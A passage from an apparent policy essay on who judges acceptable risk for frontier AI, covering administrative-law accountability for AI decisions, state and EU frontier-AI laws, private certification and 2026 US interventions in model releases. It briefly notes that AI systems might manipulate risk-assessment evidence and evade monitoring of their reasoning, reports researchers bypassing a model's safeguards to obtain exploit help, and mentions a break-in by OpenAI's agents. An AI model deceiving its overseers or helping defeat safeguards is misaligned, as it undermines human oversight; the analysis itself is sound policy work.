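People can check how a decision was made even if they can't judge whether it was right. American courts ask whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification it invented later. Caputo would ask the same of AI systems, and would have them consider public comments. He suggests that researchers might eventually verify an AI system's reasons better than a court can verify an agency's, by examining the system's internal workings or monitoring the reasoning it writes out. But these methods are still unreliable, and Anthropic's warning that AI systems might manipulate the evidence in a risk assessment applies to these checks too.

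Caputo's main examples of jobs that an AI system might do include setting the thresholds at which a developer must comprehensively evaluate a model's risks. Setting them well requires knowledge of the model, the outside world and several sciences, so he thinks delegation could be reasonable if the instructions are clear and the system follows a proper process. An accountable human might still need to accept or reject the result. Elsewhere, he suggests more cautiously that people may have to design critical risk thresholds themselves, or closely oversee the AI systems that do, because lives depend on those thresholds.

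These positions are compatible if the AI system determines when a model needs more testing and people decide how much danger is acceptable. In practice these decisions are hard to separate, because a score that triggers an evaluation also determines which models are not evaluated, and the officials who later decide about release will see only the evidence that someone chose to collect.

Administrative law also assumes that someone can be held accountable. A court can overturn an agency's rule, and a legislature can question the agency's head or cut its budget. An agency's staff care about these things, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI system. Its operators could correct or replace it, which might prevent further mistakes, but nobody would have been held accountable for the original one. This is presumably why Caputo keeps a human at the end of the process.

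The human might not provide much of a check. Kentucky's judges could overrule a recommendation with two words, yet the recommendations still changed many of their decisions. An official deciding on an AI system's proposed threshold would be under more pressure to agree, because the system might draw on far more knowledge than the official has, whereas the judges often knew as much as the checklist covered. An official who rejected the proposal would also bear the blame alone if the replacement threshold failed.

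Kentucky required judges to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, which made it easier to agree. A government that wanted officials to decide for themselves could require them to explain their acceptances too, publish how often they accept, and have them record their own judgment before they see the system's. Officials who mainly wanted to avoid blame would probably dislike all of these rules, because each one leaves evidence of what they thought.

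## Who judges acceptable risk under frontier AI laws

A safety framework used to be a promise that a developer could change or break without legal consequences. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that turn these promises into duties. But developers still decide most of what they promise, including how much risk they will accept.

### Four laws and their thresholds

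California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework and follow it. The law requires the framework to describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain the same phrase.

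The legislature did decide how bad a catastrophe has to be. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's framework, which is thousands of deaths.

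But the law doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before the developer has to hold a model back. One company could accept a yearly risk of up to 1 in 10,000 and another up to 1 in 100, and both could comply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the final votes, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

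| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, which must justify it to the EU's AI Office |
| Who tests | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders were involved | The developer, with the same disclosure | The developer, with a yearly outside audit of compliance from 2028 | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office can run its own tests |
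| Who can stop a release | The developer | The developer, which must have filed a disclosure statement | The developer | The developer; the European Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model |
| Who is answerable, and to whom | The developer, to the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services | The developer, to the attorney general and a new office in the financial services department | The developer, to the attorney general and the emergency management agency | The developer, to the Commission through its AI Office |
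| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

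For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $1 million in California and about $300 million in the EU.

None of the three state laws lets an official block a release because the model is too dangerous. The attorney general can sue for a fine if a developer misses a report, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. SB 53 also preserves whatever rights to sue victims already had.

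New York comes closest to requiring permission. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment that replaced most of it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but it need not include anything about how dangerous its models are. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A new office can demand more reporting later, and developers must pay its running costs.

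Illinois added an auditor, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move beyond relying on developers' own documents. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. It must see the unredacted documents and report any material departure from the law's requirements. But the developer hires the auditor, and the audit covers compliance. If the developer's framework permits a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and the developer follows it, the auditor has no departure to report. The fines, set out in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), are the same as New York's.

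In the EU the developer first judges whether a model's risk is acceptable, but the Commission can overrule it. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses systemic risk. Its developer can show that it complies with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, the developer defines its own risk tiers, goes ahead only if it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, and explains why. The AI Office receives this explanation and can evaluate the model itself. If the Commission has serious concerns, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and fine it for refusing. A European official could therefore decide whether a particular model is too dangerous, though no official has to do so before release.

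American regulation of medical devices, by contrast, leaves this judgement to the government. A company that wants to sell software for reading X-rays must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the software is safe and effective. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). The FDA can also order changes or recall a device, and it sometimes agrees in advance which updates a company may make without asking again. If an authorised device kills patients, the FDA can't say that somebody else made the decision to allow it.

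It would be hard to copy this for frontier models, because most of the devices do one narrow job that FDA reviewers can test, while a frontier model can do thousands of jobs, most of which aren't dangerous. Rost notes that the agency had not yet authorised any devices that use generative AI. Still, the FDA shows that a government can keep the final decision even when the company knows more about the product.

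### How developers use their freedom

Companies have used this freedom to write very different frameworks, and most of them are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scoring was done for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

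These scores are low partly because AI companies have had much less time than airlines or nuclear plants to develop good practice. Stelling and colleagues also judged the companies' documents, which may not match what the companies do. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The frameworks' weakest parts included those most relevant to who judges acceptable risk. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who could veto a release. Some companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so the individual scores are out of date.

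The thresholds also differ in kind. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared what three leading developers said about cyberattacks.

| Developer | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Two levels, based on what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | One level, based on how much extra harm the model would be expected to cause |
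| Anthropic (February 2026) | None; an earlier version named the danger but left the threshold undecided |

The same model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, because a capable model causes little extra harm if few attackers can get it. It would cross no threshold at Anthropic, although the company still tests for these abilities. Anthropic also got the highest score from SaferAI, so this doesn't make it the least careful of the three. These differences mean that an outsider can't tell from the published thresholds which company would stop first.

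Anterola and colleagues worry that this will produce a race to the bottom. If nobody can compare thresholds, a company can adopt a weak one, release sooner and claim that its commitments are similar to its rivals', which puts pressure on them to do the same. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had already weakened without a clear explanation, and that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. These findings fit a race to the bottom, but companies might also drop a commitment because it proved impractical.

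### Rules a company writes for itself

Rost calls self-regulation self-referential because the labs define safety, test whether they have met their own definition and interpret the results. He rated six arrangements for governing AI against six standards from political theory, such as accountability and whether affected people can contest a decision. The labs' voluntary commitments failed four of the six standards, more than any other arrangement. He was the only rater, and he admits he can't tell whether the commitments did badly because the models are so capable or because the commitments are voluntary.

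SB 53 now requires a company to publish its framework, and a public official can take the company to court for breaking it. But the company still defines acceptable risk, runs the tests and interprets the results. Rost points out that the law covers reporting and gives no authority over deployment.

One reply is that governments don't know enough to set the thresholds. The California report on frontier AI, quoted in the committee's analysis of SB 53, says that labs have "the most holistic information" about what their models can do. If a legislature wrote a test score into law, the score might be obsolete by the time the law took effect.

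Anterola and colleagues' own method suggests how far this argument goes. They estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack as

H = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals try a certain attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 1 per cent of the time and do $10 million of damage when they do. The yearly harm is $100 million. A new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2 per cent, so the harm rises to $300 million. The model has added $200 million. If giving it only to vetted users would prevent four fifths of that, the added harm would be $40 million.

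Engineers know more than legislators about N, P and h, but not about whether $40 million a year is a fair price for a better coding assistant.

Estimates of the risk are weak whoever makes them. Anterola and colleagues describe their own figures for cyberattacks as illustrative, and found too little evidence about biological weapons to propose any figure. If a legislature set a limit in dollars today, developers would have to show they met it using numbers that nobody could check. A strict legal limit is therefore less useful for now. But labs, despite their superior knowledge, also lack a reliable estimate of the risk, which a threshold most needs to reflect.

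The other reply is that a published framework gives the law something to enforce. Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own threshold can be fined, whereas before it might only have had bad publicity. Anthropic made a version of this argument in a letter supporting the bill, saying that competition could otherwise push labs to cut back their safety programmes.

A framework can be enforced only if it is specific enough for a violation to be proved. One developer might promise not to release any model that scores above 60 on a named test until outside experts have failed to defeat its safeguards. Another might promise to take appropriate measures if risks become severe. If both released a dangerous model too early, the attorney general could probably prove that the first had broken its promise, but would struggle to prove that the second had. The law could therefore punish careful developers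 more easily than careless ones, and give all of them a reason to write vague frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework is still legally unclear.

A developer can also change its framework. California gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so a company could apparently loosen a threshold first and explain afterwards. New York and Illinois have the same rule. New York, unlike California, explicitly asks developers to describe their approach "in detail", which may help its officials object to vague frameworks.

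The published frameworks are still useful because they make it possible to show that Google DeepMind and OpenAI define a dangerous model differently, and they give legislatures a starting point if they later want to set a common minimum. But as long as the law enforces only what each company has chosen to promise, it makes developers follow their own rules more consistently without necessarily making them safer.

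### Private certification and protection from lawsuits

Illinois makes a private auditor check whether developers comply with the law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would give private bodies a larger role. The government would license several of them, and each would set its own standards and check developers against them. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that did, and that met a "heightened standard of care", would get protection from tort lawsuits over what their customers did with their models. (A tort is a wrong, such as negligence, for which a victim can sue for compensation.)

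Ball argues that several private regulators should compete, because an ordinary regulator would adapt too slowly and nobody yet knows which rules work. He would regulate each company as a whole rather than individual models, since models now change almost weekly. He also includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient, a danger when developers choose their certifiers.

The protection would be valuable. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that criminals will use a developer's model to do $2 billion of damage, and that the courts would make the developer pay for all of it. The developer's expected cost is $20 million a year, so it should be willing to pay up to that much each year for a certificate that removes this liability, even if getting one makes nobody safer.

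Now suppose the certifier is good and its rules halve the risk. Expected damage falls to $10 million a year, so society is better off. But the victims, who would previously have been compensated, now bear the whole $10 million. They could sue the criminals, though the criminals will often be abroad, penniless or unidentified.

This example favors the current system, because courts might not make a developer pay for a customer's crime, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Victims who would have received nothing anyway lose nothing from the developer's protection from liability, and they gain if certification prevents some attacks. Ball's bargain therefore looks best for enormous harms and worst for moderately large ones, where a developer could have paid.

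Political accountability would also weaken if victims could not sue. Suppose a private certifier replaced the public agency in the example of Heron, the invented model that a gang used to shut down a chain of hospitals. The minister says that experts approved the model, the developer says that it met a higher standard than the law required, and the certifier says that it applied the rules in its licence. If the hospitals could sue, their lawyers could demand the developer's internal emails and test results, and journalists and parliamentary committees could use whatever came out in court. Without a lawsuit, the public might never learn whether the developer had ignored a warning.

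A government official would still be answerable for licensing the certifier, as the FAA was for supervising Boeing. But that official would have approved only a set of procedures, perhaps years before Heron existed. To keep both kinds of accountability, a legislature could require certifiers to publish their findings and end protection from lawsuits for any developer that hid evidence. Or it could require audits without offering that protection, as Illinois did.

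Ball's plan could expose politicians to blame, even though it hands the judgment to independent experts and makes participation voluntary for companies. Legislators would have to vote for the plan's legal protection, and after a disaster an opponent could point to that vote and accuse a politician of having stopped the victims from suing. Politicians who left the law alone would not run that risk. Ball wants private regulators for the sake of speed and experimentation, so blame avoidance isn't needed to explain his proposal.

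### Why legislators left the judgment to developers

The public record of these laws contains many reasons for leaving the thresholds to developers, but escaping blame isn't one of them. This is weak evidence against that motive, because no legislator would admit to it in a press release. Comparing what officials said with what they accepted and rejected is more useful.

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts routinely interpret the word "unreasonable", so a judge could have decided that a developer had accepted too much danger, even if the developer's own framework allowed the risk. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models, required outside audits and let the attorney general ask a court to intervene.

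Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. He also wanted rules based on more evidence and worried about innovation. He insisted that "California will not abandon its responsibility" and that consequences for bad actors must be severe and enforceable.

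Some of these reasons are hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. Like SB 1047, it focuses on the largest models, and its main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Its maximum fine is $1 million. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model cost $100 million in computing could have been fined up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat offence. The clearest difference between the bills is that SB 53 leaves developers free to decide what to release.

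Lobbying explains this quite well. According to the committee, legislators changed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns" by removing independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and keeping assessments of internally used models out of public view. Trade groups still complained that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive. Anthropic supported the bill, praising it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before and saying it would formalise what Anthropic and many other labs already did.

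New York's bill changed in the same direction. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for repeat offences. The final version reduced these limits to $1 million and $3 million. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The bill's sponsors say in their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), that they won despite millions of dollars of lobbying. Hochul's approval memo, excerpted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says she signed on the basis of an agreement to amend the bill.

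An official who feared blame should have welcomed a strict independent regulator. Newsom instead vetoed a bill that included a new state board and signed one without it, as one would expect if he were responding to lobbying or concerned for the industry. His veto was also public, so he would have been easy to blame if a model had caused a disaster the following year.

Fear of a different kind of blame may still have influenced Newsom. If a strict law had driven AI companies out of California, voters might have blamed him for the lost jobs. His message doesn't show how much he was motivated by that fear and how much by a sincere belief that the industry is good for the state. SB 53 and New York's amendment both begin with a finding that their state is "leading the world" in AI innovation, so legislators evidently had the industry's success in mind too.

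There is also some support for the explanation that legislators lacked expertise. In its findings, California's legislature mentions a wish to use "industry expertise" and says that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". But legislators who lacked only expertise could still have set the acceptable risk themselves, or given the job to an agency with engineers. Instead they removed the attorney general's power to update which companies the law covers. The technology department will now make recommendations each year, and the legislature will decide. Legislators trying to escape blame would probably not have taken that decision back. The change would have suited companies that preferred a slow legislature to an active regulator.

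Other features of the laws would make inaction harder to excuse after a disaster. Every three months, or on another schedule that it proposes, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The office can't order the company to do anything about the risk, so an official who received an alarming report could later have to explain to a committee why nobody acted. A law designed to protect officials would leave out this reporting duty. The duty does protect legislators somewhat, because they can claim credit for passing a safety law while the office is the one that received the warnings. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so voters may never see them.

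California's state senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, so a party that attacked the law after a disaster would be criticizing something its own senators had voted for. Britain's Conservatives had the same problem over the Child Support Agency.

The three state laws are weaker evidence about motive than they seem, because two of them are largely copies of California's. Hochul said that New York's law built on California's to create a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind. Illinois followed in July 2026 with what Dougherty (2026) describes as a state-driven attempt at a national standard. Newsom had already called SB 53, California's law, a blueprint for others, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois legislators who copied the wording on thresholds may have wanted only to spare companies three sets of rules. The choice to leave acceptable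 risk to developers was mostly made in California, where the record suggests that industry pressure and concern for innovation mattered more than fear of blame.

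## What governments did about frontier models in 2026

State laws leave decisions about releasing frontier models to their developers. In June 2026 the US federal government began making some of these decisions itself, ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces Trump's order to that announcement. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a classified test of how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their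 developers may then let the government examine them for up to 30 days before giving them to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

All of this was voluntary. The order didn't specify what would happen if the government found a model too dangerous, and nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Trump seemed to be leaving release decisions to developers, but there are good explanations besides fear of blame. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, says the White House cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from technology leaders. The version of the order Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. He also had little legal power to do more. Just Security's *AI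 ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a president can't create a licensing system without a statute that allows it, and the order didn't invoke one.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a few organisations for defensive work. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one.

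Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone.

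Transformer argues that the government knew this would happen and wanted to stop the release altogether. That is plausible, because the same official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. That condition would make little sense if foreign users were the only concern.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the danger. The company later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

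Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it reported that the Commerce Department's testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI launched the model the next day to about 20 companies, all of which the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

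OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model didn't reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had planned to release it publicly, so the company's framework evidently allowed a launch that the government didn't want. OpenAI went along with the government's request but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

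### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the administration announced that they had finished it, without disclosing its contents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft and submitted edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). The White House planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that the White House also planned a public event to promote the framework.

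Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the framework exempted models whose weights anyone can download, although officials were considering adding them. Nobody can withdraw these models after release.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed on 1 September to obtain information about the framework, the companies taking part and its legal basis. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself, and 28 were messages to AI labs, dated between 25 June and 17 September, identifying partners cleared for early access to a model. Officials therefore seem to have kept approving early users for more than two months after GPT-5.6's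 public launch.

### Taking decisions away from developers

The administration ordered restrictions on Fable, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An administration that wanted developers to take the blame should have let the release stand. Then, if somebody had used Fable to attack a bank, officials could have pointed out that Anthropic had chosen to release it.

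Several officials also seemed to want to make these decisions, which suggests they expected more than blame from them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter to Anthropic. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reported that this improved his standing in the administration, where a senior official praised him for "fixing a problem". Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while allies of the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

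Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Just Security quotes an OpenAI executive who said no lab should make the decision unilaterally. So the administration had support from leading companies if it wanted to ask Congress for a clear power to stop a release.

### Restricting a model without claiming the decision

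The GPT-5.6 episode fits the theory better, because the White House and OpenAI each held the other responsible for decisions about the release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the public launch. A White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already posted that the first launch was limited "at the request of the US government", according to the Center for American Progress.

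If GPT-5.6 caused a disaster, officials could say they had never approved it. They also wouldn't have to show that they had applied a standard properly, because they hadn't published one. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that even the administration didn't seem to know what a company would have to do to satisfy it.

OpenAI wanted an open launch, but the government wanted a limited one and got its way. The company formally made the decision but deferred to officials, which is the reverse of a minister signing whatever the experts recommend. The government therefore neither delegated the decision nor left it to the company by default.

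Working this way gives officials some protection from blame for a disaster but little from blame for a delay, since anyone who couldn't use GPT-5.6 could read Altman's post. That may still suit a cautious official, because a cyberattack could end a career but a two-week wait for a new model probably wouldn't.

It is hard to know how many people would believe the White House's denial. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators treated the administration as having restricted both companies' models (U.S. Senate, 2026). But they addressed the letter to six officials and asked, among other things, which agencies and officials make these decisions. If senators couldn't tell whom to hold responsible, voters would have even more trouble after a disaster.

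The Anthropic episode fits this account much less well, because Lutnick signed an order that Anthropic had to obey. Officials may have learned from the criticism and chosen a quieter method for OpenAI, or they may not have needed an order, because OpenAI agreed to the request.

### The Pentagon's refusal of Anthropic's limits

The Defense Department had already refused to let Anthropic decide how the military could use its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government wouldn't accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Tillipman describes a government-wide order to stop using the company's technology.

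Courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

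The Pentagon preferred to keep control rather than accept Anthropic's limits, even though this leaves it with more of the responsibility if the military misuses a model. A department trying to avoid blame might have welcomed the limits, because it could have told Congress that a controversial use of AI was impossible because the supplier wouldn't allow it.

But the Pentagon dispute was about how the government could use a model, not whether the public could have it. Officials could object to a developer limiting military uses they want and still welcome its deciding whether a model is safe to release, since that may spare them a decision they would rather not make. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence about release decisions than it might seem.

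### Other explanations for the informal system

The White House may have denied giving permission because it had no legal power to require permission. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on whether export rules gave the Commerce Department a sound basis for its action against Anthropic. If an official admitted that the government was licensing models, companies could quote the admission in a lawsuit. Legal risk explains the denial at least as well as fear of blame does, but it doesn't explain why the administration didn't ask Congress for the power.

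National security explains some of the secrecy. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to get a particular score, and attackers might learn from the questions. The government also said that it had compiled its lists of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. Tillipman accepts that the tests should be secret but objects to hiding the standard and leaving companies no real way to challenge a designation.

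Security is a weaker explanation for hiding the legal basis. The government identified a draft executive order as its record on that subject and withheld it under an exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice, not the one for national security. Governments routinely keep legal advice private, so withholding the draft isn't necessarily evasive.

Another possible explanation is the administration's hostility to Anthropic. It may have made officials quicker to resort to an order, but it can't explain why they restricted OpenAI's model too. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June order was about safety or was an attempt to crush a company the government disliked. It is suspicious that Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request, but Anthropic had reportedly refused to pause when asked, while OpenAI agreed. The government also lifted the controls after eighteen days,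 which it had little reason to do if it wanted to destroy the company.

The best alternative explanation is bargaining power. Tillipman points out that the leading developers already sell to the federal government and want to sell more, and that they all saw what happened to Anthropic. Agencies could make participation in the voluntary framework a condition of a contract without a new law. Just Security argues that broad discretion also lets the administration reward its allies and punish its enemies. A published standard would limit that discretion, because a company that met it could demand to be left alone.

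The administration moved away from independent regulation, although officials who fear blame should welcome an independent regulator. CAISI, a civilian testing unit inside the federal standards agency, had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models. The June order gave the NSA's director the power to designate covered models, and a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. White House offices, not CAISI, asked OpenAI to limit its launch. Bargaining power is therefore a better explanation than fear of blame for why officials took control, though fear of blame may have influenced how they denied doing so.

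Fear of blame may matter more to the officials who buy AI for government departments. Tillipman writes that no agency wants to be responsible for choosing a model that later causes a major cyber incident. A buyer who can say the model went through the central assessment has some protection from blame, even though the assessment was never meant to certify that a model is safe.

### Testing without a veto in Britain

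Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release but can't block them. Anthropic lists it among the organisations that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Critics summarised in Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* said the institute had made some progress towards breaking them. Anthropic still released the model, which became unavailable in Britain three days later because of a decision made in Washington.

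British ministers haven't argued that AI companies should judge themselves. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in October 2023, he said that developers shouldn't mark their own homework and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But he also said that Britain wouldn't rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. He wanted the government to do its own testing but left release decisions to the developers. In its first King's Speech, in July 2024, the Labour government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Those requirements could range from publishing a safety policy to getting permission for each release.

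A minister who only wanted to escape blame would have been unwise to set up the institute, because its warnings, like the reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, could make inaction harder to excuse after a disaster. Ministers could truthfully say they had no power to stop the release, but they would then have to explain why they hadn't asked Parliament for that power. Britain seems to have wanted the information despite this risk. Sunak's stated reasons for not regulating were caution about the technology and support for innovation. Those reasons would also suit a minister who didn't want to make the final decision, so his speech doesn't establish his motive.

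### Scoring the five predictions

| Prediction | Result from these events |
|---|---|
| 1. People blame an official less when someone else made the decision | Not tested |
| 2. Officials give away decisions that attract blame and keep those that bring credit | Weak support |
| 3. Officials decline the final decision even when they could make it | Contradicted by the US administration, but Congress fits it better |
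| 4. Officials step in when doing nothing becomes more embarrassing | Mixed |
| 5. After a failure, officials point to whoever held the decision, at little cost | Not tested |

The first and fifth predictions are about what happens after a harm, but neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 had caused a disaster to assign blame for. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents is a better test of the fifth prediction.

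The administration was inconsistent on the second prediction. It disowned the release of GPT-5.6 but took credit for the return of Anthropic's models. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That statement will be embarrassing if someone later uses Fable to carry out a major attack. An official thinking carefully about future blame would have let Anthropic announce the news alone.

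The administration's conduct counts heavily against the third prediction, since it used a power it may not have had. Congress could settle who decides by passing a law, but in June Axios described it as "frozen on AI as midterms loom". The delay could come from fear of an awkward vote before an election, from lobbying, or from ordinary disagreement about what the law should require. Some members have tried to act, however. The five senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a statute, and the Center for American Progress mentions two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

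Officials acted without waiting for a public scare, contrary to the fourth prediction. They restricted Anthropic's models because of an Amazon report that the public hadn't seen, and they limited GPT-5.6 before its launch. But if Anthropic's tests were right, other models could do everything the report described, so technical evidence doesn't explain such a strong reaction very well either.

The report may have made it riskier for officials to do nothing. Amazon had raised its concerns with Bessent, so after an attack, investigators could have asked why the government had ignored the warning. If that worried officials, fear of blame made them stricter with a developer rather than more willing to let it decide.

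## Who answered for the OpenAI and Hugging Face break-in

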